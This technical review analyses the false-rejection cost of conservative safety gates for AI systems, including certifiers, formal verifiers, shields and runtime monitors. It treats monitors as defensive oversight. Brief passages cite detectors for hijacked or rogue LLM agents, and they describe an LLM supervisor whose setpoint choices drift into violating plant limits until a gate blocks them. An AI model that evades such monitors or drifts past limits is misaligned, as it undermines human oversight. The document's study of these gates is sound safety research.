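# Measuring the false rejection cost of conservative safety gates for AI deployment

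## Safety gates and their two kinds of error

A safety gate is a check that an AI system's proposed behaviour must pass before it takes effect. The proposal can range from one movement of a robot arm to a new set of network weights for a factory controller. If the gate rejects the proposal, the system falls back on stopping, asking a person, or handing control to a simpler program that engineers understand better.

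Because safety gates work from incomplete information, they sometimes let through something unsafe (a false acceptance) or block something that would have been safe (a false rejection). Developers mostly judge gates by false acceptances, because these can cause accidents. False rejections are harder to notice, since nobody sees how a blocked action would have turned out, but a gate that makes them often enough is useless.

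### Four kinds of gate

A certifier evaluates a whole policy, the learned rule by which a system chooses its actions, before the policy is deployed. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a certifier for industrial plants, tested on simulations of papermaking and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark in process control. The certifier runs the candidate policy under disturbances such as sensor noise and delay, concentrating on conditions near the border between success and failure. It then estimates the policy's risk of failure and adds a margin based on how far it underestimated the risk of 500 other policies. It returns Deploy if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, and No-Deploy if the estimate alone exceeds 5%. Otherwise, it abstains and a conventional controller runs the plant.

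A formal verifier tries to prove that a neural network has a given property for every input in a given range, rather than testing it on sample inputs. The classic benchmark is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* how 13 tools did on 186 questions about these networks, with about two minutes for each. The three best tools answered all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 47. A gate that relies on such a tool accepts a network if the tool proves the property, and must reject it if the tool runs out of time.

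A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, checks a policy's actions one at a time as it runs. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide shields for learning agents and small grid worlds to try them in. Their software uses a model of the world to compute in advance how risky each action is in each state, meaning the probability that the agent ends up somewhere unsafe even if it behaves as safely as possible from then on. The user chooses how many steps to look ahead and how much risk to allow; the sample code uses 15 steps and 5%. One version of the shield removes the riskier actions from the agent's options before it chooses. The other lets the agent choose, then replaces any choice that is too risky with a safe action, such as braking or doing nothing.

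A runtime monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when it detects or predicts trouble. *SAFE* (2025) presents one for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor computes a failure score during the task, and once the score passes a threshold, the robot aborts the task or a person takes over. Anomaly detectors, which react to inputs unlike a network's training data, are also runtime monitors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm prevents nothing unless another component has the authority to intervene. When such a component is in place, an alarm amounts to a rejection.

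### The error table

Every gate decision falls into one of four cells. The numbers come from an invented example in which a gate judges 10,000 proposals, 100 of them unsafe. It stops 90 of the unsafe proposals and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal is safe | correct acceptance: 9,405 | false rejection: 495 | 9,900 |
| Proposal is unsafe | false acceptance: 10 | correct rejection: 90 | 100 |
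| Total | 9,415 | 585 | 10,000 |

The false accept rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the gate lets through, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The false reject rate is the share of safe proposals that it stops, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. The table assumes that someone has settled which proposals were safe, though people can disagree about this. Acceptance volume is the share of all proposals that the gate lets through, here 94%. For a gate that certifies a region of states or inputs, acceptance volume can instead mean the size of that region, so anyone who quotes it has to say which measure they used. The precision of rejections is the share of rejected proposals that were unsafe, here 90 of 585, or about 15%.

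Published work uses many other names for these quantities, and "false positive" is the most likely to mislead. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, count a rejected invalid input as a true positive, so their false positive is a valid input that the monitor rejected. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checkers written by language models, a positive case is one that should pass, so a false positive would be a false acceptance.

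Papers also use different denominators for these error rates. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) counts false accepts as a share of everything accepted and false rejects as a share of everything rejected. On that basis, the invented gate has a false accept figure of 0.1% instead of 10%, and a false reject figure of 85% instead of 5%, with no change in its behaviour. Jang and colleagues report that 4.4% of the policies their certifier deployed failed, which is also a share of acceptances. Their other main figure, 88.6% coverage, is the share of policies that received a firm verdict of either kind. It would include safe policies that wrongly received No-Deploy, so neither figure gives the share of safe policies that the certifier refused.

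### When hazards are rare

A precision of 15% looks poor for a gate that catches nine hazards in ten and rarely troubles safe proposals. The cause is the mix of proposals. Safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so 5% of the safe group is a far larger pile than 90% of the unsafe group. The relation is a simple product:

correct rejections ÷ false rejections = (unsafe proposals ÷ safe proposals) × (share of unsafe proposals caught ÷ false reject rate)

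For the invented gate, the last factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and the product is 18/99, the same ratio as 90 to 495. If unsafe proposals become ten times rarer, at 10 in 10,000, the same gate catches 9 of them and still stops about 500 safe proposals, so fewer than 2% of its rejections are correct. For half of its rejections to be correct, its false reject rate would have to fall to about 0.9% in the first case and 0.09% in the second. As a rule of thumb, when unsafe proposals become ten times rarer, the false reject rate must also fall tenfold to keep precision the same.

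Overlooking this effect is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can predict unethical behaviour before it happens, guards against it by computing precision at an assumed base rate of 8%, roughly the share of real chatbot queries that are malicious. *StepShield* (2026), which compares ways to detect when agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with software tools) go rogue, does the same at 8.1%. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), by contrast, a verifier checked agents' finished work on retail tasks, and most of it was wrong. In that paper's row of the table below, "unsafe" means an invalid result, not a physical hazard.

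| Gate | Unsafe share of proposals | Unsafe proposals caught | False reject rate | Precision of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented gate | 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Invented gate, rarer hazards | 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 8.1% | 95% | 5.6% | 60% |
| Pattern-based detector in *StepShield* | 8.1% | 86% | 78% | 9% |
| Retail verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | 60% | 61% | 17% | 84% |

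The retail verifier stops safe proposals more than three times as often as the invented gate and misses far more of the bad ones, yet 84% of its rejections are correct. A gate's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of safe and bad proposals it faced. The same caution applies to the finding in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe runs. That share would be higher in a deployment with proportionally fewer unsafe runs than the test data.

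*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how far false alerts can outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of ranking a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless run. When 2% of runs were attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At 0.1%, only about one alert in 250 was true. This detector and others also flagged harmless runs from a deliberately difficult set more often than ordinary harmless runs.

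### Two gates that know nothing

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) argue in *Bounded Loops* that a gate's owner must publish both its false accept rate and its false reject rate, because either one alone can make a useless or dangerous gate look good. A gate that rejects everything has a false accept rate of zero, and a gate that accepts everything has a false reject rate of zero. They consider the accept-everything gate worse because it also issues a certificate for the broken work.

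Between accepting every proposal and rejecting every one, a gate can reject a fixed percentage at random. If it rejects 30%, its false reject rate is 30% and its false accept rate is 70%. The two rates add up to 100% whatever percentage it rejects. A gate distinguishes safe proposals from unsafe ones only to the extent that its rates add up to less than 100%, and checking this requires both rates.

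Some gates reject everything in practice. In one batch of 222 checking programs in *VerifierBench*, between 68 and 75, depending on the test condition, rejected every case, and these programs produced over 93% of all false rejections. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) describes a learned gate that screened successive updates to a controller and was periodically retrained on the accumulated data. After step 42 of 500, it rejected every update. Some formal guarantees allow this outcome. Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that a policy is unsafe and still receives Deploy is at most 10%, but a certifier that never deploys anything also meets this bound.

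One defence is to measure how much useful work the agent still completes with the gate in place. *NOMOS* (2026), which screens the tool calls of language-model agents against a written company policy, counts tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule. On retail tasks, total completions fell slightly with the gate, from 239 to 229. But completions that involved a violation fell from 52 to 11, so clean completions rose from 187 to 218. If the gate had cut violations by stopping the agent from working, clean completions would have fallen.

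### Soundness, completeness and conservatism

Engineers call a gate sound if it never accepts an unsafe proposal as long as its assumptions, including its model of the world, hold. They call it complete if it accepts every safe proposal. A gate that rejects everything is trivially sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A conservative gate rejects any proposal it cannot establish is safe. For shields, the closest property to completeness is what *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if taking it would make safety impossible to guarantee.

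The collision-avoidance networks show that a sound tool can be far from complete. Several tools gave no wrong answers on them, but the best proved 139 properties while three others proved 115, 80 and 54. Used as a gate, the weakest of these would have rejected 61% of the safe cases, with no false acceptances. The competition's scoring favours such caution. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 and no answer scores zero, so a tool that guesses must be right more than 15 times for each mistake to gain points overall. Soundness in practice also depends on the software. Ladner and colleagues list at least one wrong or unsupported verdict for eight of the 13 tools in the main track.

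Most gates have a threshold, and its setting, called the operating point, determines both error rates. A stricter setting lowers false acceptances and raises false rejections. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when proposals must also pass a second check, false acceptances cannot rise and false rejections cannot fall. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a certifier for robot policies, requires a policy to meet five conditions, including zero collisions and a limit on the length of each work cycle, so a policy that never collides with anything still fails if it works too slowly.

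### Why designers prefer conservative gates

False acceptances are usually considered worse than false rejections because they are harder to undo. A missed hazard may injure someone or wreck a plant, while after a needless stop the system can normally try again or continue under its fallback. Jang and colleagues reason this way when they write that abstaining "only incurs fallback cost". Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, put safety ahead of performance wherever the two need balancing. An experiment in *RoboStep* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in robot training, with no physical danger involved. The researchers added artificial errors to a gate that decided whether a simulated robot had finished each step of a task. With 30% false acceptances, the trained robots' success rate fell from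 94% to 22%; with 30% false rejections, it fell to 66%. After a false rejection the robot could attempt the step again, whereas a false acceptance moved the training on from a step the robot had not completed.

The argument weakens when something else already guards against disaster, or when stopping is itself dangerous. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), on automating repetitive computer tasks, treats a wrong block as worse than a wrong pass when other guardrails are in place, and sets its gate's threshold to keep wrong blocks within a fixed limit. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking, a common fallback for autonomous vehicles, may not be safe on a highway.

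## When a rejection is false

The error table and the false reject rate both depend on the proposals already being sorted into safe and unsafe. That sorting must be independent of the gate, because if the gate's own verdict decided what counts as safe, no rejection could be false. An independent standard is hard to set because "safe" has several meanings, and the same rejection can be false under one and correct under another.

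### Four standards of safety

In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car is travelling at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian standing at the kerb, 20 metres ahead. The driving policy's proposed action is to hold speed and line for one more second. The gate is running in silent mode, so it records "reject" but does not intervene. The pedestrian does not move, and the car passes with half a metre to spare.

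Whether the rejection was false depends on a few more facts. After the extra second, the car is a little under 12 metres from the pedestrian. Prompt braking would stop it in 9 metres, but the policy is slow to recognise a person in the road, so it needs 14. About one pedestrian in 2,000 steps out at a moment when this policy would hit them.

| Standard | Question | Answer for this proposal | The rejection was |
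|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did the run end without harm? | Yes, there was no contact | false |
| Risk limit | Was the probability of harm below a stated limit? | It was 1 in 2,000 | false if the limit is 1 in 1,000, correct if it is 1 in 10,000 |
| Recoverability | Could some later course of action still have prevented harm? | Yes, prompt braking | false |
| Own policy | Would the policy's own later actions have prevented harm? | No, it brakes too late | correct |

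The outcome standard is the easiest to apply, since it requires only a record of what happened, but its result depends partly on luck. If this had been the one pedestrian in 2,000, the same proposal, made on the same information, would have counted as unsafe. Over many runs the luck averages out, and the share of runs that end in harm estimates the probability of harm, which the risk-limit standard requires. This works only for proposals that the system carried out, because a proposal that the gate actually blocks has no outcome to record.

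Recoverability is a suitable standard for a shield, because a shield can step in again a second later and brake. Whether a situation is recoverable can change quickly. At 12 metres, another second at the same speed leaves less than 4 metres, and braking no longer helps if the pedestrian steps out. Recoverability also depends on what the pedestrian can do in the model. If anyone on the pavement might step out at any moment, ordinary driving down a shopping street fails the standard, and a gate that forbids it makes no false rejections by that standard.

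The own-policy standard is stricter than recoverability. If the policy's own actions would prevent harm, then some course of action would, but other actions might prevent harm even when the policy's own would not. The own-policy standard suits a certifier that approves a whole policy and does not intervene afterward. Designers can also combine either standard with a risk limit. Pranger and Könighofer's shield does this with recoverability, and Jang and colleagues' certifier does it with the own-policy standard.

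*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes an experiment that shows the gap between recoverability and the own-policy standard. A language model set purity targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Before each target took effect, the gate copied the simulated plant, ran the copy forward for 30 minutes with that target held constant, and checked nine limits. In some runs, a disturbance pushed the product away from its specification, and the language model adopted the disturbed purity as its new target, then did so again as the plant drifted further.

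Each early target passed the checks on all nine limits. Those targets were safe by the recoverability standard, because holding them would have kept the plant within its limits for at least the half hour simulated. They were unsafe by the own-policy standard, because the language model kept changing the targets in response to the drift. In one run without the gate, the lighter liquid reached 69% of the bottom product, against a limit of 3%. Blocking the first of these targets would therefore have been a false rejection by the recoverability standard but a correct rejection by the own-policy standard.

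### Unknowns, abstentions and warnings

When a formal verifier runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which leaves open whether the network has the property. The resulting rejection is false only if the network was in fact safe. The equivalent case in Rosenthal's gate is a crash in the forward simulation. The gate then blocks the proposal and logs the block under a separate heading, so readers can count these blocks separately. None occurred in 1,839 proposals.

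A gate that abstains passes the decision to someone or something else. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot gate that can accept a request, reject it, defer it until conditions allow, or escalate it to a supervisor. A deferred request may run a few seconds later, and an escalated one may run once a person approves it. The user then loses some time but still gets the action, unless the approval never comes.

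What an evaluator counts as a false rejection can change the reported rate severalfold. Suppose a gate receives 100 safe proposals and accepts 90. It wrongly rules 2 unsafe, blocks 5 because it runs out of time, and refers 3 to a person, who approves them all. The rate is 2% if only wrong verdicts count, 7% if timeouts count too, and 10% if every interruption counts. A false reject rate should measure the share of safe proposals that never went ahead, which is 7% here, but readers also need the breakdown to see whether the remedy is a better test, a faster solver or a quicker supervisor.

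A warning that an input is unusual raises a different difficulty, because the warning can be perfectly accurate and still cause a false rejection.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

People use anomaly detectors in the hope that a network makes its mistakes on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs, so that detecting those inputs also catches the mistakes. The alternative is to score the monitor directly on mistakes. It should reject an input if the network gets it wrong and accept it otherwise.

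Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a network can still label most inputs correctly when they differ from ordinary ones. Their network correctly labelled 94% of ordinary test photographs. As they increased the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show at what point a photograph becomes unusual. A monitor that rejected every photograph at the first step would correctly detect that they differed from the ordinary ones, but it would discard four correct answers for each wrong one it stopped.

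They then simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs, using the known labels, across 27 test sets and two networks. When the unusual photographs showed kinds of objects the network had never learned, every rejection was right by both standards, because none of the network's possible answers was correct. When the photographs had altered brightness or blur, or tiny changes designed to cause errors, many of the rejected answers were correct. The perfect detector also accepted the network's mistakes on ordinary photographs, so even in the tests with unfamiliar objects it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors.

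The same group had scored two monitors by each standard in a smaller experiment, reported in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022). They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it was 79% accurate on ordinary test images. One monitor looked for odd patterns in the network's internal features. The other used features from an auto-encoder, a separate network trained to compress and rebuild images. Those features carry no information about the classifier's answers. The researchers set both monitors to reject 30% of the training images, to make them cautious, and altered the lighting of test images to create unusual inputs.

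Scored on the classifier's mistakes, the two monitors offered a trade-off. The figures in the paper are shares of all images. Dividing them by the shares of wrong and right answers gives the rates used here:

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder features | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier's own features | 23% | 23% |

The auto-encoder monitor caught more mistakes than the monitor built on the classifier's features, but it also rejected more correct answers. The feature-based monitor rejected right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it did no better than rejecting 23% of images at random.

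When monitors were scored on finding altered images, the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher safety gain, the paper's term for the share of hazards that a monitor removes. It led on that measure under both standards, but the lead meant something different under each. Under the altered-image standard, rejecting a brightened photograph counts as a success even if the classifier labelled it correctly, and accepting an ordinary photograph counts as a success even if the classifier got it wrong. The score therefore doesn't show the trade-off between removing hazards and keeping correct answers, which an operator would want to know about.

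The order does change when more monitors are compared. Guérin and colleagues compared six, and one called Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the network's mistakes but was not the best at finding unusual inputs. Scoring monitors on mistakes also avoids having to define "unusual", which is one reason *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses that standard to study how to set monitors' thresholds.

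Aviation researchers have since found the same gap in a safety-critical task. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images. Converted in the same way, the results are:

| What the monitor checks | Wrong images caught | Correct images rejected |
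|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Brightness, saturation and two other image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| The network's internal features | 20% | 8% |

The first two monitors were barely better than chance at identifying the network's errors. But the position monitor rejected images taken outside the approved approach path, as its designers intended. Someone who thinks the system should not operate there will call all of those rejections correct.

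The image-statistics monitor produced the clearest example of false rejection. When the researchers added the lightest of three levels of noise, it rejected almost every image, including more than 99% of those on which the network had found the runway correctly. It detected the altered images almost perfectly but was useless for identifying the network's errors. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. Its rarity would limit how often false rejections happen, but rejecting a correct result would still be a false rejection.

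Scoring on errors still requires deciding what counts as an error. The runway study counted a prediction as wrong unless the overlap between the predicted and true outlines was at least 70% of their combined area. Most applications use 50%. At 50%, more of the network's predictions would count as correct, including more of those the monitors rejected. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another test, which discards a prediction if the network's internal features lack the content the network normally relies on. A prediction could fail that test and still be correct, so a gate that used the test would also need to be scored against actual errors.

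### Rates that cannot show a false rejection

An evaluation can report an excellent false reject rate because its design makes a bad one impossible. To score the gate in the distillation study, Rosenthal needed to know which proposals were truly unsafe, and derived the answer from the gate's own logged margins, using the same threshold that the gate used for blocking. The labels matched the gate's verdicts on all 1,839 proposals, which gave an interception rate of 100%, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. Rosenthal describes the exercise as a check that the log is consistent and does not present the score as a success. The same labels would also give a false reject rate of zero.

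An outside standard might give a very different answer. The gate blocked 590 proposals, 534 of them because of an upper limit of 99% on the purity of the top product. The plant's specification was also exactly 99%, and its controller tended to settle slightly above that, between 99.004% and 99.06%. At one operating point the gate stopped all 50 runs at the first step because the specification itself failed the test. An engineer who saw no danger in a product that was 99.06% pure would call those rejections false. Rosenthal made one such judgement midway through the evaluation, adding a tolerance of one millionth after rounding errors caused the gate to treat a plant exactly at its specification as unsafe.

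Test cases that are too easy have a similar effect. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the gate blocked 490 of a robot's 507 unauthorised requests and none of its 493 authorised ones. But all five comparison methods also had a false reject rate of zero, including one with no gate. Another of the five checked each request a second time, against force and speed limits 10–15% tighter, and still blocked no authorised requests. That suggests the test contained few authorised requests close to the limits, where a gate would be expected to make mistakes. Qin and colleagues attribute the zero to the simulation's clean boundary between authorised and unauthorised requests, and expect false rejections in real use.

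The zero also covers only the check made before an action starts. A second component watches the robot while it moves, and the researchers varied its sensitivity from 0 to 1. At the top setting, it detected 96% of violations and let no unsafe action continue. The paper acknowledges that higher sensitivity brings more false alarms, but it reports no false alarm rate for this test, so the most sensitive setting looks at least as good as any other on every reported measure.

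A second judge may disagree with the gate, but that judge may be wrong too. Researchers rarely investigate such disagreements fully, but they did for *NOMOS*, a gate that checks agents' tool calls against company policy. They replayed the gate over recorded runs in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and collected 109 calls that the gate would have refused. A language model then read the policy and the conversation, and judged 57 of the 109 calls permissible. If it was right, more than half of the refusals were false.

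Most of that figure came from a single ambiguity. In 48 of the 57 cases, the customer had said yes once to several changes. The gate required a separate yes for each change, while the judge accepted one for the whole batch. In six of the other nine cases, the transcripts supported the gate, which had required the customer to be authenticated first. The remaining three were false refusals. The gate had blocked customers with basic-economy tickets from changing cabin while keeping the same flights, which the airline's policy allows. The researchers found a fourth false refusal among those the judge had endorsed, where the judge had misread the same clause in the same way as the gate. The number of false refusals was therefore 4 if each change needs its own approval and 52 if one approval covers a batch.

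A set of hand-written reference rules would have missed all four because it contained the same over-broad ban on changes to basic-economy bookings. In a wider replay, those rules agreed with all 228 of the gate's airline refusals. The language-model judge was also too unreliable to use alone. In a separate audit, its verdicts differed from the reference rules on 77 calls, and the transcripts showed that 30 of those verdicts contained factual errors. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside a 24-hour cancellation window. Two judges can agree because they share a mistake, so the useful evidence came from checking disputed refusals against the record and from examining undisputed cases as well.

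### Whether a missing proof is an error

A designer of conservative gates might object to counting these rejections as errors, because such a gate is working as intended when it stops a proposal that has not been proven safe. Safety engineers usually place the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the machine, and nobody knew the proposal was safe at the time of the decision.

Although the objection is right about blame, a false reject rate measures a loss, and the user loses the safe behaviour whether the gate reaches a wrong conclusion or none. If a missing proof never counted as an error, the weakest of the collision-avoidance verifiers compared earlier would have the same perfect record as the best, even though an operator relying on it would have turned away 85 safe cases that the best would have cleared. Treating "safe" as "proved safe" also means judging the gate by its own test,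 as in the distillation study.

The objection is stronger when no available tool or test can determine whether a network has a property, because calling its rejection false is then only a guess. Evaluations should count such cases separately. Suppose a gate rejects 100 proposals, and later work shows that 20 were safe and 30 were unsafe, while 50 remain unsettled. The number of false rejections is between 20 and 70, and better verification tools can narrow that range without any change to the gate.

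## How much safe behaviour a formal verifier accepts

A sound verifier rejects some safe networks because it rarely computes the exact set of outputs a network can produce, which takes too long for all but small networks. Instead, it computes a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one, a method called over-approximation. If every output in the larger set is safe, so is the network. If some are unsafe, the verifier can't determine whether the network can actually produce them, so a gate that relies on the verifier has to reject the network.

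### A safe network that fails the check

Suppose a network takes one number, x, between 0 and 1. It has two hidden neurons that each pass x on unchanged, and its output is the first neuron minus the second, which is always x − x = 0. The safety requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.3, so the network is safe.

The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every quantity with the range it can take. Each neuron ranges from 0 to 1, so the calculated difference between them ranges from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. The network fails because this output range extends above 0.3. The calculation ignores that both neurons carry the same number, so it includes the impossible case where one is 1 and the other is 0.

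Splitting the input range reduces the error. If x lies between 0 and 0.5, the same calculation gives −0.5 to 0.5, which still fails. If the range is split into quarters, each quarter gives −0.25 to 0.25, and the network passes. This takes four checks instead of one, and the number of checks rises steeply with the number of inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so splitting each into quarters would give 1,024 boxes to check.

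A verifier can also track the formula along with the range, which lets it cancel the terms in x − x. Real networks contain nonlinearities that don't cancel this way, so tools bound each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs, which leaves the bounds somewhat loose. According to Ladner and colleagues, the leading tools in this year's competition combine such linear bounds with splitting.

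### Errors that grow with each step

Over-approximation is worse when a network controls a moving system. The verifier computes every state the system could reach after one step, feeds that enlarged set back into the network, and enlarges it again. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on 12 such problems. As with the collision-avoidance networks, one tool's proof of safety can show that another tool's rejection was false.

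| Controller | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | proved in 33 s | proved in 58 min | unknown |
| Double pendulum | unknown | proved in 67 s | proved in 14 min |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | proved in 7 min | proved in 2 min | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved in 2 s | proved in 22 s | proved in 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

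Each of the first three controllers is safe by the competition's specification, but a gate built on one of the tools would have rejected it. No tool was the most permissive in every case. CORA verified the quadrotor controller far faster than CROWN-Reach but failed on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach resolved by splitting the starting conditions into 225 boxes.

The two navigation controllers do the same job, but researchers trained one of them on whole sets of states instead of single points. That made it much easier to verify, and JuliaReach could prove it safe. A developer who expects a network to be formally verified can therefore train it in a way that makes false rejection less likely.

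When a tool can't verify a controller for the full set of starting states, it may verify it for a smaller set. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor for starting positions and speeds within 0.004 of zero, where the problem specified 0.4. That is a hundredth of the range in each of six dimensions, or one trillionth of the volume. On a problem where a cart balances a pole, CORA succeeded with 40% of the range in each of four dimensions, about 2.6% of the volume. Reporting only that the tool "verified the controller" would leave out these differences, so anyone quoting a proof needs to state the starting set it covers.

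The docking problem remains open. Simulated runs look safe, but the set CORA computes grows explosively over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. The starting conditions also matter, because at its fastest and closest the spacecraft begins at a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation would exceed the limit.

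### Accepting only weights near a safe network

The verifiers above examine a finished network, but a system that keeps adjusting its own weights needs a gate that can check each adjustment quickly. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) analyses the limits of learned classifiers and proposes a Lipschitz ball verifier as an alternative. This verifier accepts new weights only if they lie close enough to weights already known to be safe.

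In the main example, a network with 240 weights steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Two numbers determine how close is close enough:

- The margin, m, is the shortest distance between the robot and any obstacle when the known safe network steers it through a fixed set of test journeys.
- The Lipschitz constant, L, is an upper limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The size of a change is its length: square the change in every weight, add the squares and take the square root.

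The gate accepts any change shorter than r = m/L. Such a change shifts the path by less than L × r = m, which is too little to reach an obstacle. The guarantee covers only the test journeys and holds only if L really is an upper limit.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* reports a margin of 0.3260 and an L of 44.57 for this controller, so the radius r is 0.0073. Ordinary updates in the experiment add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each of the 240 weights. The length of such an update is about 0.01 × √240 = 0.155, or 21 times the radius. About 19% of these updates leave the controller safe, but the paper puts the chance that the gate accepts one at less than one in a million.

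The false reject rate follows from those two figures. A sound gate accepts only safe updates, so the share of safe updates that it accepts is

share of all updates accepted ÷ share of updates that are safe < 0.000001 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.000005

The gate therefore rejects more than 99.999% of safe updates. Out of 10,000 ordinary updates, about 1,900 would be safe, and the gate would almost certainly reject all of them. One in a million overstates the chance that the gate accepts an ordinary update, because the lengths of these updates cluster so tightly around 0.155 that the geometry gives a probability below one in 10²⁶⁰.

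A comparison on updates of the same size shows that safe updates were available. Over 200 steps, a shield that could run the full simulator before deciding accepted 78 safe updates and no unsafe ones, while the ball verifier accepted none. The verifier was much faster, taking 0.01 milliseconds per check in the main experiment, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

### Two acceptance figures for the same updates

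The result reverses when the updates are about 30 times smaller. At a standard deviation of 0.00033, the gate accepted all 500 updates, but the appendix to the same paper gives an acceptance rate of about 50% at that scale.

The lengths of the updates support the figure of 500 accepted out of 500. The average length is about 0.00033 × √240 = 0.0051, well inside the radius of 0.0073, and lengths typically vary by only about 0.0002 in either direction. For half of the updates to fall outside, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.0073 ÷ √240 = 0.00047. The 50% figure probably comes from updates with that larger standard deviation. On two other simulated robots, the experiment set the standard deviation to the radius divided by the square root of the number of weights, and the gate accepted 107 and 105 updates out of 200.

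The gate accepted all 500 updates because the proposals had changed, not because it had become better at recognising safe ones. Its radius was the same, but the proposals now all fell in a region with no unsafe updates, so it had nothing to filter out. The same gate can look perfect or useless depending on the size of the updates, so an acceptance rate quoted without that size is misleading.

The permitted radius is also larger when an update changes fewer weights. The network's time constants, which set how quickly its neurons respond, affect the robot's path less than its other weights do. An update that alters only the time constants has a permitted radius 37 times larger than one that alters the whole network.

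### The price of a proved limit

The experiment estimated the L of 44.57 by changing the weights in 300 ways, measuring how far the path moved each time, and multiplying the steepest response by 2.5. A proved L allows a much smaller radius. For another controller with 240 weights, the radius was 0.0021 with the proved L and 0.026 with the estimated one. For a controller with 17,408 weights, the two radii were 0.00003 and 0.024. The proved version would reject most of the updates that the estimated version accepts, even though every update sampled inside the larger balls was safe.

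Scrivens tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found many safe updates outside even an estimated ball. An updated model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, stayed below twice its original value. All 50 updates sampled inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside. The gate would have accepted 50 of the 142 safe updates, a false reject rate of 65%. That rate depends on how many updates Scrivens sampled inside and outside the ball, so it does not predict the rate in training.

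The experiment capped the radius in that test at 2.53, half the length of the vector of starting weights. Without the cap, the radius would have been m/L, or about 97. All eight unsafe updates lay more than 1.5 times the capped radius from the centre. If any of them lay within 97, the estimated L was too low, and the uncapped gate would have accepted an unsafe update. The gate may therefore have rejected the unsafe updates because of the cap rather than the m/L formula.

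### Moving the ball

A system confined to one small ball soon stops finding improvements. Scrivens addresses this with ball chaining. After a batch of accepted updates, the system picks the best one, simulates it to confirm that it is safe, and measures a new margin and a new L there. It then draws a new ball around those weights and repeats the process. Each move requires a full safety test, but the updates in between need only the quick distance check.

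Over ten balls, the obstacle-avoiding robot's performance score rose by about 10%, and its weights moved about 3.5 times the radius of the first ball. In the run that the paper reports ball by ball, the gate became stricter as the controller improved, because better routes passed closer to the obstacles. The margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007.

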